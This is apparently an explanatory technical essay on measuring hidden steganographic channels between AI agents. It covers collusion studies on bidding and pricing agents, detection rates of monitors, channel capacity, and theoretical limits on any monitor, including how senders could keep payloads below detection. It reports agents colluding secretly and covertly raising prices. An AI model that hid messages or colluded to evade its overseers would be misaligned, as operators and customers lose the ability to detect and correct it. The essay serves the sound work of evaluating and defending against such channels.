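# Scoring hidden channels between AI agents: capacity, false positives and base rates

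## Hidden messages, collusion and the quantities to be scored

Steganography means hiding one message inside another so that a reader of the open message does not notice the hidden one. Language models are well suited to this because most sentences have several acceptable wordings, and the choice among them can carry information. Companies now use these models as agents that bid, negotiate and review one another's work. Two agents with a private code could therefore coordinate secretly in messages that their human supervisors read. How much to worry about this depends on a few measurements, some from cryptography and some from the statistics of detection.

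### The prisoners' problem

In 1984 Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories, published a puzzle about two prisoners in separate cells who want to plan an escape. The warden will let them exchange messages only if he can read everything, so they must hide the plan inside the messages he reads. Later work keeps the same roles of sender, receiver and monitor, and the monitor may be a person, a model or a statistical test. The hidden message is called the payload, and the way of passing it is called a hidden channel.

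*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) traces the problem to systems for verifying a ban on nuclear tests, in which the host of a communication channel could decrypt each message and check that it held only what both sides had agreed on. In Simmons's simplest case, two different ciphertexts decrypt to the same approved message, and the sender chooses which one to transmit. The host decrypts it and finds the expected text. The receiver, who knows both encryption keys, works out which one the sender used and so learns one bit that the host misses.

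The original scheme set aside some redundant bits to prove that a message was genuine, but each hidden bit used up one of them, which made forgery easier.

Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) extended the problem to language-model agents in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*. They define collusion as coordination between agents that departs from the rules the system's designer intended, at the system's expense. Collusion is secret when it uses hidden channels that look innocuous. They consider monitors of several strengths. The weakest reads every channel, while a stronger one also sees each agent's internal state and can simulate what the agent will do. Either kind may also intervene by injecting messages or, if it has access to the agents' states, by altering those states. A detection rate measured for one kind of monitor is weak evidence of how well another kind would perform.

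Motwani and colleagues also explain why a penalty can push agents towards secrecy. Suppose an agent's objective is the sum of a primary goal, such as profit, and a score for good conduct that falls if a monitor catches it colluding. Collusion raises profit by the same amount whether it is open or secret. If secrecy always works, the secret colluder also keeps its full conduct score, so it outscores both the honest agent and the open colluder. An agent can therefore come to collude secretly just by optimising a badly specified objective, without any intent to deceive. Motwani and colleagues also rank honesty above open collusion, which requires the further assumption that the penalty exceeds the gain. The weak point of the argument is the assumption that the monitor never catches secret collusion, which people can test by measurement.

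### A few bits in a repeated auction

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a procurement platform on which supplier agents from competing firms bid for a contract every round. If some of the suppliers agree in advance who will win each round, they can take turns winning at inflated prices while each bid looks defensible. They only need to communicate the winner's name. Ghanem puts this payload at one to three bits a round. The figure is a design assumption for a planned experiment rather than a measurement, but the arithmetic is sound, since one bit can pick between two suppliers and three bits can pick among eight. At three bits a round, fifty rounds add up to 150 bits, or fewer than nineteen characters of ordinary computer text.

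Human bidders have done something close to this. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, studied a sale of American radio licences that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. Bidders named prices to the dollar, often in the millions, so choosing the last three digits cost almost nothing. When USWest and McLeod were competing for Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378, USWest bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod held the high bid. McLeod retook Waterloo at a higher price and bid again on Rochester. USWest then bid $62,378 on a third market where McLeod was ahead, and won Rochester. Naming one of the auction's 493 markets takes just under nine bits.

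Six of the 153 registered bidders signalled regularly, through such codes or plain retaliation. They won about 40% of the spectrum on sale, measured by the population it covered. On two of the three blocks of licences, they paid $2.50 per person covered, compared with $4.34 for everyone else. Cramton and Schwartz call their evidence circumstantial. In the markets where a winner had warned off a rival, prices were not appreciably lower than their model predicted. They suspect that those markets were unusually contested and that the threat of punishment held prices down elsewhere. The money at stake was large relative to the size of the signal, but it remains unsettled how much of the price difference the signalling caused.

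The digits were also visible to anyone, and the authorities noticed them. A language-model agent could put the same instruction into its choice of phrasing, the timing of a bid or the order of its queries.

### Message, agreement and outcome

The operator of the procurement platform could set a monitor to look for a hidden message, an agreement to collude, or a harmful joint outcome such as prices above the competitive level. People use "collusion" for all three, which causes trouble because any one can occur without the others.

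In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two pricing agents, each working for a different firm, competed for 300 rounds. Their instructions told them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The agents could communicate only through their prices. In 42 runs, split between two versions of the instructions, prices settled above the level that one-shot competition would produce, and under one version total profits came close to a monopolist's. A 2026 revision of the paper reports the same result with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and a similar one in first-price auctions. A reluctance to start price wars seems to be part of the cause. When the experimenters replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set higher prices. A detector of hidden messages would correctly find none here, even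 though customers would overpay.

Agents can also agree to collude and then not do it. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents a side channel that their teammates could not read. A judge model rated the conversation for collusion from 0 to 5, and a second measure compared how well the pair and the rest of the team did for themselves. Some pairs planned to collude in text but then often chose ordinary cooperative actions, which the paper calls "collusion on paper". The reverse also happened. With no instruction to collude, the pair's advantage over its teammates rose in 11 of 19 models, while the judge's rating rose by a point or more in only 2. The 11 of 19 is weak evidence on its own, since chance would produce a result at least that high about a third of the time. Across models, the two scores had a weak negative correlation, so a monitor that reads only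 the conversation will flag different agents from one that reads only the actions.

Agents can also coordinate without altering the wording of their messages. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes work by Guo and colleagues in which every message was true and harmless by itself, and the agents coordinated through the sequence of messages. It is debatable whether this counts as hidden, but a detector that looks for odd wording will miss it.

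A hidden message does not always mean collusion. A supplier's agent might put an invisible mark in its written bids so that the firm can later prove who wrote them. Or the sender may use a code that the receiver fails to follow. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, built a simulated market in which the first letter of one seller's message told a partner whether to hold or lower its price, one bit an hour. When the plain words of the message contradicted the letter, the partner followed the letter in only 25 of 44 hours.

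His own test therefore measures whether the partner uses a hidden code rather than whether one is present. He rewords the message without changing its meaning, then checks whether the partner's pricing changes more than the pricing of an uninvolved copy of the same model put in the partner's place. The difference was 0.59 with the code and about zero without it, on a scale where 1 would mean that the partner's behaviour changed completely and the copy's did not change. The test does not measure the level of prices, and it would miss a code that worked through the choice of what to say.

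### Alarms and real cases

Denamganaï also ran a more ordinary monitor, a language model that read every seller's messages and judged whether the market contained collusion. Its answers form a two-by-two table for the ten markets with the code and no plain-word signal and the ten in which nobody had instructions to collude.

| | Covert code in use | No collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 6 (true positives) | 9 (false positives) |
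| No alarm | 4 (false negatives) | 1 (true negative) |

Reading down the columns gives two of the standard rates. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of real cases that raise an alarm, here 6 of 10, or 60%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of innocent cases that raise an alarm, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Reading across the top row gives precision, the share of alarms that are real cases, here 6 of 15, or 40%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real, which the experimenter set at 50%.

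A market drawn at random from this set had a 50% chance of containing the code, and a market that set off the monitor's alarm had a 40% chance. Ten markets in each column are too few to show that the monitor is worse than guessing, but the table gives no evidence that it is better.

The false alarms occurred because the sellers without instructions talked openly about price floors, which the monitor classified as collusion. That was a mistake if the target is a covert code between two particular sellers, but several of those nine alarms might be true positives if the target is any talk of propping up prices. Evaluators have to define the target before they count anything.

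A second monitor read only the messages of the seller who sent the code. It answered "no" in every market, so its FPR was zero, the best possible score, but its true-positive rate was also zero. Reporting only one of the two rates can make a useless monitor look good.

Using both rates corrects the incentive argument of Motwani and colleagues, because monitors catch some secret colluders and also punish some honest agents by mistake. If every alarm brings the same penalty, secret collusion benefits an agent on average when the gain from it exceeds the penalty multiplied by (true-positive rate − FPR). That difference is negative for the monitor in the table, so any gain would be enough.

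The base rate also depends on the unit being counted. In the spectrum auction, regular signallers made up 4% of the bidders but won 40% of the spectrum. A monitor might classify messages, agents, rounds or whole markets, and its precision on one unit does not carry over to another, mainly because precision falls as real cases become rarer.

### Moving the threshold

Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it reaches a chosen threshold. That threshold, together with the resulting true-positive rate and FPR, is the monitor's operating point. Denamganaï asked his monitor five times about each market and took the majority answer, so his threshold was three votes. A threshold of five votes would have lowered both rates or left them unchanged.

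To see the trade-off between catching rigged auctions and wrongly flagging honest ones, suppose a monitor scores eight auctions for suspicion. The four rigged ones get 9, 8, 5 and 3, and the four honest ones get 7, 4, 2 and 1.

| Alarm at a score of | Rigged auctions flagged | Honest auctions flagged | True-positive rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 or more | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 75% | 25% |
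| 3 or more | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 100% | 50% |

A ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots the true-positive rate against the FPR for every possible threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where nothing raises an alarm, and ends at the top right, where everything does. The area under it, the AUROC, summarizes the curve in one number and equals the chance that a random rigged auction scores higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, the rigged auction scores higher in thirteen of the sixteen such pairs, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81.

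AUROC doesn't show how well a detector works at low false-positive rates. If one honest auction got the highest score of all and the other three got the lowest, the AUROC would still be 0.75, but no threshold could catch any rigged auction without also flagging a quarter of the honest ones. An operator with thousands of honest rounds to process cares almost only about the far left of the curve, where few honest rounds are flagged. Ghanem therefore plans to fix the FPR first, at 1% or 0.1%, by setting the threshold at the score that only that share of known innocent cases exceeds, and to report the true-positive rate there. At 0.1%, an experimenter expects one false alarm per thousand innocent cases, and so needs several thousand of them to estimate the rate accurately.

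None of these rates measures how much information the suppliers exchanged. For that, the platform's operator needs the number of bits that reach the receiver after subtracting decoding errors. The operator also needs to know how detectable the channel is at that same rate, since a code that nobody can spot may also be too slow or too garbled to name a winner. Another quantity to score is the share of flagged suppliers who actually colluded, which may be small if only a few auctions in a thousand are rigged. Negative results need scoring too, because the monitor that answered "no" in all fifty markets missed the code in the twenty where it was running.

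## How many bits a hidden message delivers

### The writer's freedom as a ceiling

How much a text can hide depends on how freely the sender could choose its wording. If a supplier's agent could end its bid with any of eight equally suitable sentences, its choice can carry three bits. If the platform's form accepts only "yes" or "no", the answer can carry one bit at most. It carries less when everyone expects a "yes". Shannon's entropy measures this freedom:

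H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

X is the text, x is any text the agent might have written, and p(x) is the probability that it would ordinarily write x. An agent that ordinarily answers "yes" 95% of the time has an entropy of 0.29 bits per answer. It could send a full bit per answer by answering "no" half the time, but an observer who knew its habits would soon notice the change.

The ceiling therefore applies to a sender who keeps to the ordinary mix of texts. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) derives that for such a sender, the expected number of hidden bits in a text cannot exceed the entropy of the visible text, given the prompt. The receiver learns about the payload only through the text, so it cannot learn more bits than the text contains. If hiding a message leaves the frequency of every possible text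 unchanged, the entropy is the same as it would be without a hidden message.

A long essay has more room for a hidden message than a one-word answer because the entropy of a text is the sum of the entropy at each token (a word or piece of a word), given everything before it. Most tokens add very little. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) sorted the tokens of models' written reasoning by entropy and found that the lowest 60% contributed almost nothing to the total. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) sampled a million tokens of similar text, and four in five had less than one bit of entropy. Reasoning may be more predictable than a sales pitch, but any text has stretches where the next word is nearly certain.

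Multiplying bits per token by the length of a reply can overstate its capacity if the bits were measured only at tokens with a real choice. If a 200-token reply has 40 such tokens, worth 1.5 bits each, and the other 160 offer no choice, it has room for 60 bits. Multiplying 1.5 bits by all 200 tokens gives 300 bits, which is too high. The correct figure comes from multiplying 1.5 bits by the 40 usable tokens, or the average over all tokens (0.3 bits) by 200.

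### From payload to delivered bits

The nominal payload is the number of bits that the sender tried to hide. The exact-recovery rate is the share of messages that the receiver decodes without a single mistake, and bit accuracy is the share of individual payload bits that come out right. None of these is the amount the receiver learned. For that, Ghanem uses mutual information, measured over a batch of rounds:

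I(M; M̂) = H(M) − H(M | M̂)

M is the message sent and M̂ is the message decoded. H(M) is the receiver's uncertainty before reading anything, and H(M | M̂) is the average uncertainty left afterwards. The difference is the number of delivered bits.

Accuracy can be high even when the mutual information between the sent and decoded messages is zero. If a bidding ring plans for one supplier to win 60% of the rounds, a receiver who names that supplier every time will be right 60% of the time without reading any messages. The mutual information is zero because the decoded message never varies.

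An experimenter who has only the exact-recovery rate can still put a floor under the delivered bits. Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty can remain:

H(M | M̂) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(N − 1)

N is the number of possible messages and e is the probability that the decoded message is wrong. The function h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the entropy of an event that happens with probability e. It accounts for the receiver's uncertainty about whether the decoding failed. The other term accounts for the uncertainty about which of the other N − 1 messages was sent, which matters only in the fraction e of cases where the decoding failed.

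A 4-bit message has 16 possible values, and if they are equally likely, H(M) is 4 bits. If the receiver recovers all of it correctly 60% of the time, e is 0.4, h(e) is 0.97 and e log₂ 15 is 0.4 × 3.91, or 1.56. The message then delivers at least 4 − 0.97 − 1.56 = 1.47 bits.

How much more it delivers depends on how the failures look. All the rows below have a 60% exact-recovery rate.

| What happens in the other 40% of cases | Bit accuracy | Delivered bits |
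|---|---|---|
| The receiver gets one of the 15 wrong messages at random | 79% | 1.47 |
| Each bit fails independently of the others | 88% | 1.88 |
| The receiver gets nothing, and knows it | 60% | 2.40 |
| All four bits flip together | 60% | 3.03 |

When all four bits flip together, the receiver can narrow the message down to two candidates. This gives the receiver twice as much information as the random errors in the top row do, even though fewer of the individual bits are right. Multiplying the payload by the exact-recovery rate gives 2.4 bits, which is correct only if the receiver knows which messages failed. Dimgba and Williams (2026) use this kind of count in *StegoGuard-LM*, a test of defences against hidden messages. They credit the full length of a message when it arrives intact and zero otherwise, and call the result "successful covert bits".

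For a single bit the sums are simpler. A binary symmetric channel carries a 0 or a 1 and flips it with probability q, whichever it was. Its capacity, the most information that any code can get through reliably per use, is

C = 1 − h(q)

where C is in bits and h is the same function as before. If the receiver guesses a one-bit message right 60% of the time, then q = 0.4 and C = 1 − 0.97 = 0.03 bits. At q = 0.5 the capacity is zero. At q = 1 it is a full bit again, because a receiver who is always wrong can simply reverse every answer.

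The same 60% recovery rate that delivers at least 1.47 bits with sixteen possible messages delivers only 0.03 bits with two, because blind guessing would already succeed half the time with two messages, compared with one time in sixteen with sixteen. Evaluations should therefore never average recovery rates across payloads of different sizes.

Amounts as small as 0.03 bits are also hard to measure. Over fifty rounds of a one-bit message, a receiver who guesses at random will appear to gain about 0.014 bits a round on average. In Denamganaï's simulated market, the partner followed the coded letter over the plain words in 25 of 44 hours. If the two instructions were equally common and errors in both directions equally likely, that comes to about 0.013 bits an hour, no more than a random guesser would appear to gain over the same number of hours. An evaluator can check for this by shuffling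 the decoded messages among the rounds, which removes any real link, and recomputing the estimate.

### Paying for reliability

A sender with an unreliable channel can repeat each bit and let the receiver take a majority vote. On the channel that works 60% of the time, sending each bit three times raises the success rate to 65%, and reaching 95% takes about 65 transmissions. But repetition lowers the information delivered per round. A bit received with 95% accuracy carries 0.71 bits of information, which over 65 rounds is 0.011 bits a round, compared with 0.029 without repetition. The majority vote discards some of the evidence, since a vote of 33 to 32 counts the same as one of 60 to 5.

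Error-correcting codes do better by encoding many payload bits together across many uses of the channel. Shannon proved in 1948 that some code can make errors as rare as the sender likes at any rate below capacity. But at 0.029 bits a round, even the best code needs at least about 34 rounds on average to deliver each reliable bit. A fifty-round auction has room for around 1.5 bits, so the ring could pick between two suppliers once but could not name a winner every round. Shannon's result also relies on long blocks of data, which a ring can't wait for if it needs an answer before the next bid closes.

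A high recovery rate can come from a good channel or from heavy repetition on a bad one. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs both the number of payload bits, excluding redundancy, and the number of rounds or tokens used.

### Per token, per message and per episode

Dimgba and Williams show that two channels in the same text can differ widely in capacity. One of their methods hides a bit in the choice of every token, and another swaps certain words for agreed synonyms. A 67-token reply about debugging a data pipeline carried 67 bits by the first method and 2 by the second.

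Both channels here use the same reply, so they rank in the same order in every unit. The ranking can depend on the unit when messages differ in length and number. Suppose two pairs of agents on the procurement platform collude, one through short notes attached to bids and the other through long compliance reports.

| | Bid notes | Compliance reports |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per message | 20 | 1,000 |
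| Delivered bits per token | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Delivered bits per message | 10 | 30 |
| Messages per auction | 50 | 2 |
| Delivered bits per auction | 500 | 60 |

The notes carry more bits per token and over the whole auction (the episode), but the reports carry more per message. The right unit depends on what the colluders need. To name a winner in each round, they need each message to deliver two or three bits in time. To leak a 256-bit password, they need enough bits in total, which the notes would deliver within one auction and the reports would not.

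Even "bits per token" has two meanings. Feng and colleagues define it as the expected number of bits in a text divided by the expected number of tokens. If a 10-token reply and a 990-token reply each carry 10 bits, this definition gives 20 bits over 1,000 tokens, or 0.02 bits per token. Averaging the two replies' rates instead gives about 0.5, because the short reply counts as much as the long one.

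### What headline rates leave out

Two agents must share a code before they can exchange hidden messages. In Dimgba and Williams's experiment, the receiver needs the sender's model, the visible prompt, a secret seed and further settings to decode the token-choice messages. It needs the shared codebook and a list of the word positions in use to decode the synonyms. Dimgba and Williams supplied all this from stored records, and they state that their bit rates exclude the communication needed to share it.

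Whether that matters depends on how often the information changes. Two agents can agree on a 128-bit key once and use it for years, and a channel that carries three bits a round delivers that many bits in 43 rounds. But if the list of word positions changed with every reply, sending it could easily take as many bits as the synonyms carried, which was between one and four.

Dimgba and Williams planned to hide a message in each of 160 replies by swapping synonyms, but 52 replies had no word they could swap. Averaging over only the other 108 overstates the yield per reply by almost half. They also included a message only if it decoded perfectly before any defence was applied. This makes sense for testing defences, since encoder failures would otherwise look like successful protection. But it guarantees the 100% recovery rate at that stage, so that rate doesn't measure how often the encoder works.

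Finally, a decoder can return bits that carry no information. When a second language model rewrote the replies that used the token-choice method, no message survived intact, but the decoder still produced partial output. Of the 946 returned bits that the experimenters could compare with the original, 469 (49.6%) were correct, about what tossing a coin would give. A rewriter with some random variation left 1,067 of 1,968 bits correct (54%). At face value, 54% corresponds to about 0.005 bits of information per returned bit, or ten bits over 312 rewritten replies. Even this amount is uncertain because each original message appears three times in the count, and Dimgba and Williams do not claim that any information got through.

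In a later part of the same experiment, the token-choice decoder returned an average of between 6 and 12 bits per reply, again without recovering one complete message. Every message that arrived intact used synonyms, but ranking the channels by bits returned would have put token choice first.

### Is capacity length times entropy?

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* states that the hidden capacity of an n-token message is proportional to n·H(X), where H(X) is the model's entropy per token given its legitimate task. The survey estimates this at several bits per token for typical agent communication. n·H(X) is the correct upper limit for a sender whose messages follow the same distribution as ordinary ones, provided that H(X) is averaged over the tokens actually written. To reach that limit, the sender and receiver must share the model, the prompt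 and a secret key, the message must be long enough to make fixed overheads negligible, and the receiver must recover the exact tokens the sender chose.

Under those conditions, existing methods come very close to the entropy limit. Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, report using around 100% of the available entropy without changing the distribution of the text. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) guarantees a rate that approaches the average token entropy as the message gets longer, but that guarantee is of little use for a payload of one to three bits.

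The receiver sees only text, so it may not recover the same tokens the sender used. "Weekend" might be one token or "week" followed by "end", and a receiver who splits it differently from the sender will usually lose the rest of the message. *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography* (Jiang, 2026) cites Yan and Murawaki's finding that 5–10% of 128-bit messages were lost this way with models of seven billion parameters.

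Jiang proves that avoiding such errors makes some of the entropy unusable at every step, including steps where no confusion occurs. The proof assumes that the text must keep its ordinary distribution, decoding must never fail, and the receiver follows only one reading of the text as it goes. Jiang's own method loses only this unavoidable amount, which was 7.2–9.0% in English, Chinese and Japanese. An older method, SyncPool, kept just 14% of the entropy in English when the model could use its full vocabulary. A receiver that tracks several readings at once can use nearly all the entropy, but has to run the model more often.

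The formula does not hold for rewritten text. The token-choice replies carried one bit per token until another model reworded them, after which the decoder did hardly better than chance. The number of bits delivered then depends on how much of the sender's choice survives in the version the receiver reads, rather than on the entropy of the original text.

"Several bits per token" also looks too high for most deployed agents. Researchers convert entropy into a branching factor, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with aligned models, which are further tuned to follow instructions. It used Llama-2 and Llama-3 models on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that alignment cuts the branching factor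 two- to fivefold overall, a loss of 1 to 2.3 bits per token. Near the start of a text, the factor can fall from 12 to 1.2, or from 3.6 bits per token to 0.26, and it usually drops further as the text goes on. Newer models may differ, but companies mostly deploy aligned models as agents, so the base-model figure is the wrong one to use.

A sender can exceed the ceiling by departing from the ordinary mix of texts. The token-choice method in *StegoGuard-LM* hides one bit in every token, even where only one token was likely, which probably explains why one of its replies contains "calenders" and "schedulING". Timing and tool calls also have entropy, which a calculation based on the text alone leaves out.

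Even the lower figures could be enough for collusion, because colluders may need to send only a few bits. With a ceiling of 0.26 bits per token, a sender who came close to it could fit a three-bit payload into about a dozen tokens.

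## What theory says any monitor can detect

A three-bit payload in a dozen tokens helps a bidding ring only if nobody notices it. The chance that it goes unnoticed depends on how much the sender's messages differ from the ones it would otherwise have written. Given the size of that difference, standard statistical theorems limit how well any possible monitor can detect the payload.

### Two definitions of a secure channel

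Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the monitor's job as a choice between two hypotheses. Either a message came from the ordinary distribution of cover text, P_C, or it came from the distribution of text that carries hidden messages, P_S. He first presented the model in 1998 and published the journal version in 2004. It measures security by the divergence between the two distributions:

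D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) ln(P_C(x) / P_S(x))

The sum runs over every possible text x. The logarithm measures how strongly x points towards cover text, so D is the average strength of that evidence over cover text. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is 1.44 bits. A scheme is ε-secure if D is at most ε. It is perfectly secure if D is zero, which happens only when the two distributions are identical.

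The agent that ordinarily answers "yes" 95% of the time can send a full bit per answer by saying "no" half the time. D is then 0.95 ln(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.5), or 0.49 nats per answer. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.83 nats, so anyone reporting a divergence must state its direction.

Cachin's monitor only reads messages. It may have unlimited computing time and know both distributions exactly. No real monitor is that strong, but any limit on this one also applies to all weaker ones.

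Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, in *Provably Secure Steganography* (first version 2002, journal version 2009), limit the monitor's computing time instead. They object that earlier information-theoretic definitions need secret keys of unlimited length and an oversimplified model of ordinary communication, in which the order of messages may not matter. Their monitor is given the hiding method and a description of how ordinary messages depend on earlier ones. It also chooses the hidden message and lacks only the key. It then receives either stego text or cover text and guesses which it received.

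A monitor's advantage is its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. A scheme's insecurity is the largest advantage any monitor can reach within a fixed number of computing steps and samples. If the insecurity is 0.01, no monitor within those limits can have an advantage more than one percentage point above that of random guessing.

The two definitions can give different results for the same scheme. Suppose two agents use one 128-bit key for years. A monitor with unlimited time could try every key until one produced sensible messages, so the divergence over those years is large. But no real monitor could try 2¹²⁸ keys. A limit calculated from the divergence still holds, but it far overstates what real monitors can detect.

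Hopper and colleagues prove that secure schemes exist for any sufficiently varied kind of communication, given the ability to sample ordinary messages and a one-way function, meaning a calculation that is easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist. The simplest scheme in the paper carries information without changing how often any text is sent. The sender drafts a message as usual, and a secret function, different for each message, assigns the draft a 0 or a 1 at random. If that is the wanted bit, the sender sends the draft. Otherwise the sender writes another and sends it whatever its bit. A text with ordinary probability p is therefore sent with probability ½p + ½p = p.

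The receiver, who knows the function, reads the right bit about three times in four, which delivers 0.19 bits per message. Hiding a block of λ bits takes about 2^λ drafts, and Hopper and colleagues prove that no scheme that works on every kind of channel from samples alone can do much better. Naming one of eight suppliers would take about eight drafts per bid, which is very little work for a language model, while a 20-bit block would take about a million drafts.

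The proof requires a perfect source of samples that can return to the same point in the conversation and write another, independent draft. Hopper and colleagues call this the weakest point of their constructions. A person asked for a second draft will remember the first, so the two won't be independent, and a real monitor could exploit that.

### From divergence to a detection rate

However complicated a monitor is, there is some set of texts on which it raises an alarm. The FPR is the probability of that set under P_C, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is its probability under P_S. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest gap between the two probabilities that any set of texts can have, so TPR ≤ FPR + TV. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, states that TV is at most √(D/2). Together they give

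TPR ≤ FPR + √(D/2)

Ghanem applies this bound to colluding agents, using an example of 0.005 nats per decision. Half of that is 0.0025, and its square root is 0.05, so no monitor's true-positive rate can exceed its FPR by more than five percentage points. At an FPR of 0.1%, the true-positive rate is at most 5.1%.

A sharper bound comes from the data-processing inequality. An alarm is a summary of the text, and summarizing cannot create evidence. The divergence between "alarm" and "no alarm" in the two cases therefore cannot exceed the divergence between the texts themselves:

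FPR ln(FPR / TPR) + (1 − FPR) ln((1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR)) ≤ D

At an FPR of 0.1%, a true-positive rate of 0.8% makes the left side 0.0049, just under the limit of 0.005, while a rate of 0.9% makes it 0.0058, which exceeds the limit. So at this FPR, no monitor can catch more than about 0.8% of stego messages, less than a sixth of what the simpler bound allows.

| FPR | Highest TPR by Pinsker's inequality | Highest TPR by data processing |
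|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| 47.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% |

Pinsker's inequality permits the same five-point gap at every FPR, but the gap requires more divergence at low FPRs than near 50%. Flagging 52.5% of stego texts and 47.5% of cover texts requires 0.005 nats. Flagging 5.1% and 0.1% makes an alarm 51 times as common in stego text, which requires at least 0.047 nats. Operators work at low FPRs, where Pinsker's bound overstates what monitors can detect. A sender can therefore use over nine times the divergence in Ghanem's example and still keep detection below 5.1% at an FPR of 0.1%.

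A monitor can reach the 0.8% ceiling if the cover and stego distributions differ in only one feature. If that feature is a phrase that occurs in 0.1% of cover texts and 0.8% of stego texts, the monitor should flag every text that contains it. Most differences of the same size are harder to use because they are spread thinly over many texts.

### Evidence over many messages

A monitor that keeps records can judge an agent on all its messages together. If the messages are independent, their divergences add up, so fifty messages at 0.005 nats each give 0.25 nats. If each message depends on earlier ones, the divergences still add up, provided each is measured given the conversation so far.

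How much that helps depends on the kind of departure. Suppose each message gets a suspicion score that follows a bell curve, and hiding a payload raises the average score by a tenth of a standard deviation. This shift also comes to 0.005 nats per message (half the square of 0.1). Over n messages, the payloads raise the total score by an amount proportional to n, while its random scatter grows with √n, so the signal-to-noise ratio grows with √n. The table below uses an FPR of 0.1% for the whole batch.

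| Messages judged together | Total divergence (nats) | Ceiling on TPR for any departure | TPR of the best monitor for the small shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.8% | 0.14% |
| 50 | 0.25 | 23% | 0.9% |
| 200 | 1 | 64% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 99.3% | 53% |

In a fifty-round auction with one message a round, the best possible monitor would catch fewer than one in a hundred agents that hid their payload this way. After a thousand rounds it would catch about half, but only if it had kept the earlier messages and could attribute them all to the same agent.

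### The square root law

A sender can respond to growing evidence by hiding less in each message. The square root law describes how much less. Andrew Ker, Tomáš Filler, Jessica Fridrich and colleagues developed it for hidden messages in digital images. If a scheme is imperfect, the total payload a sender can hide at a fixed risk of detection grows only with the square root of the number of messages.

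The reason is that small departures from the cover distribution leave very little evidence. Divergence is zero when the sender hides nothing and can never be negative, so it starts flat and curves upwards as the hiding rate rises. For a small rate of r hidden bits per message, it is roughly k·r², where k depends on the scheme. *Fisher Information Determines Capacity of ε-Secure Steganography* (Filler and Fridrich, 2009) relates this coefficient to Fisher information, which measures how sharply a distribution responds to a small change. A payload of m bits over n messages has a rate of m/n, so the total divergence is n·k·(m/n)² = k·m²/n. For this total to stay constant, m can grow only as fast as √n.

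If k is 0.005 nats at one bit per message and the sender will accept 0.25 nats in total, the sender can hide 71 bits in 100 messages and 707 bits in 10,000, so sending a hundred times as many messages increases the payload only tenfold.

*Imperfect Stegosystems* (Filler, 2011) tested the law on JPEG images of different sizes. It plotted the largest payload that kept a detector's error rate fixed against the number of usable elements in the image. The fitted slopes were 0.53 and 0.54, close to the 0.5 that the law predicts. A payload proportional to image size would have given a slope of 1. But in a later experiment on batches of up to 16,000 photographs, the safe payload grew with roughly the 0.85 power of the number of images.

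The law is a problem for the ring on the procurement platform, which has to name a winner every round and so can't send hidden bits less often as the auction goes on. If the ring's scheme is imperfect, its total divergence grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and a monitor that knows both distributions will eventually catch it almost every time. Leaking a password is easier to hide because the sender can take as long as it likes.

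Several conditions have to hold for the law to apply:

- Hiding must change the distribution of the messages, and the sender must be unable to undo the change elsewhere in the text.
- The monitor must know the cover distribution well enough to notice small departures that persist. If its picture of ordinary text is wrong, more messages will not correct the error.
- Any dependence between messages must fade with distance. The proofs cover independent elements and Markov chains, in which each element depends directly only on a limited stretch of what came before.
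- The number of messages must be large, since the law describes a trend and gives no safe payload for any particular case.

The exact growth also depends on what the sender can do. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking the law "with a pinch of salt" and cites models in which the payload grows in proportion to √n·log n or to n. The extra logarithm can arise because a sender who makes about √n changes also chooses where to put them, and that choice carries information. The models with linear growth include computationally efficient schemes, and the paper attributes the difference to disagreement over which schemes are realistic.

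### Schemes with no divergence

If the divergence per message is zero, observing more messages does not help the monitor detect the channel. The square root law then does not apply, and the safe payload grows in proportion to the number of messages, up to the entropy limit of each message.

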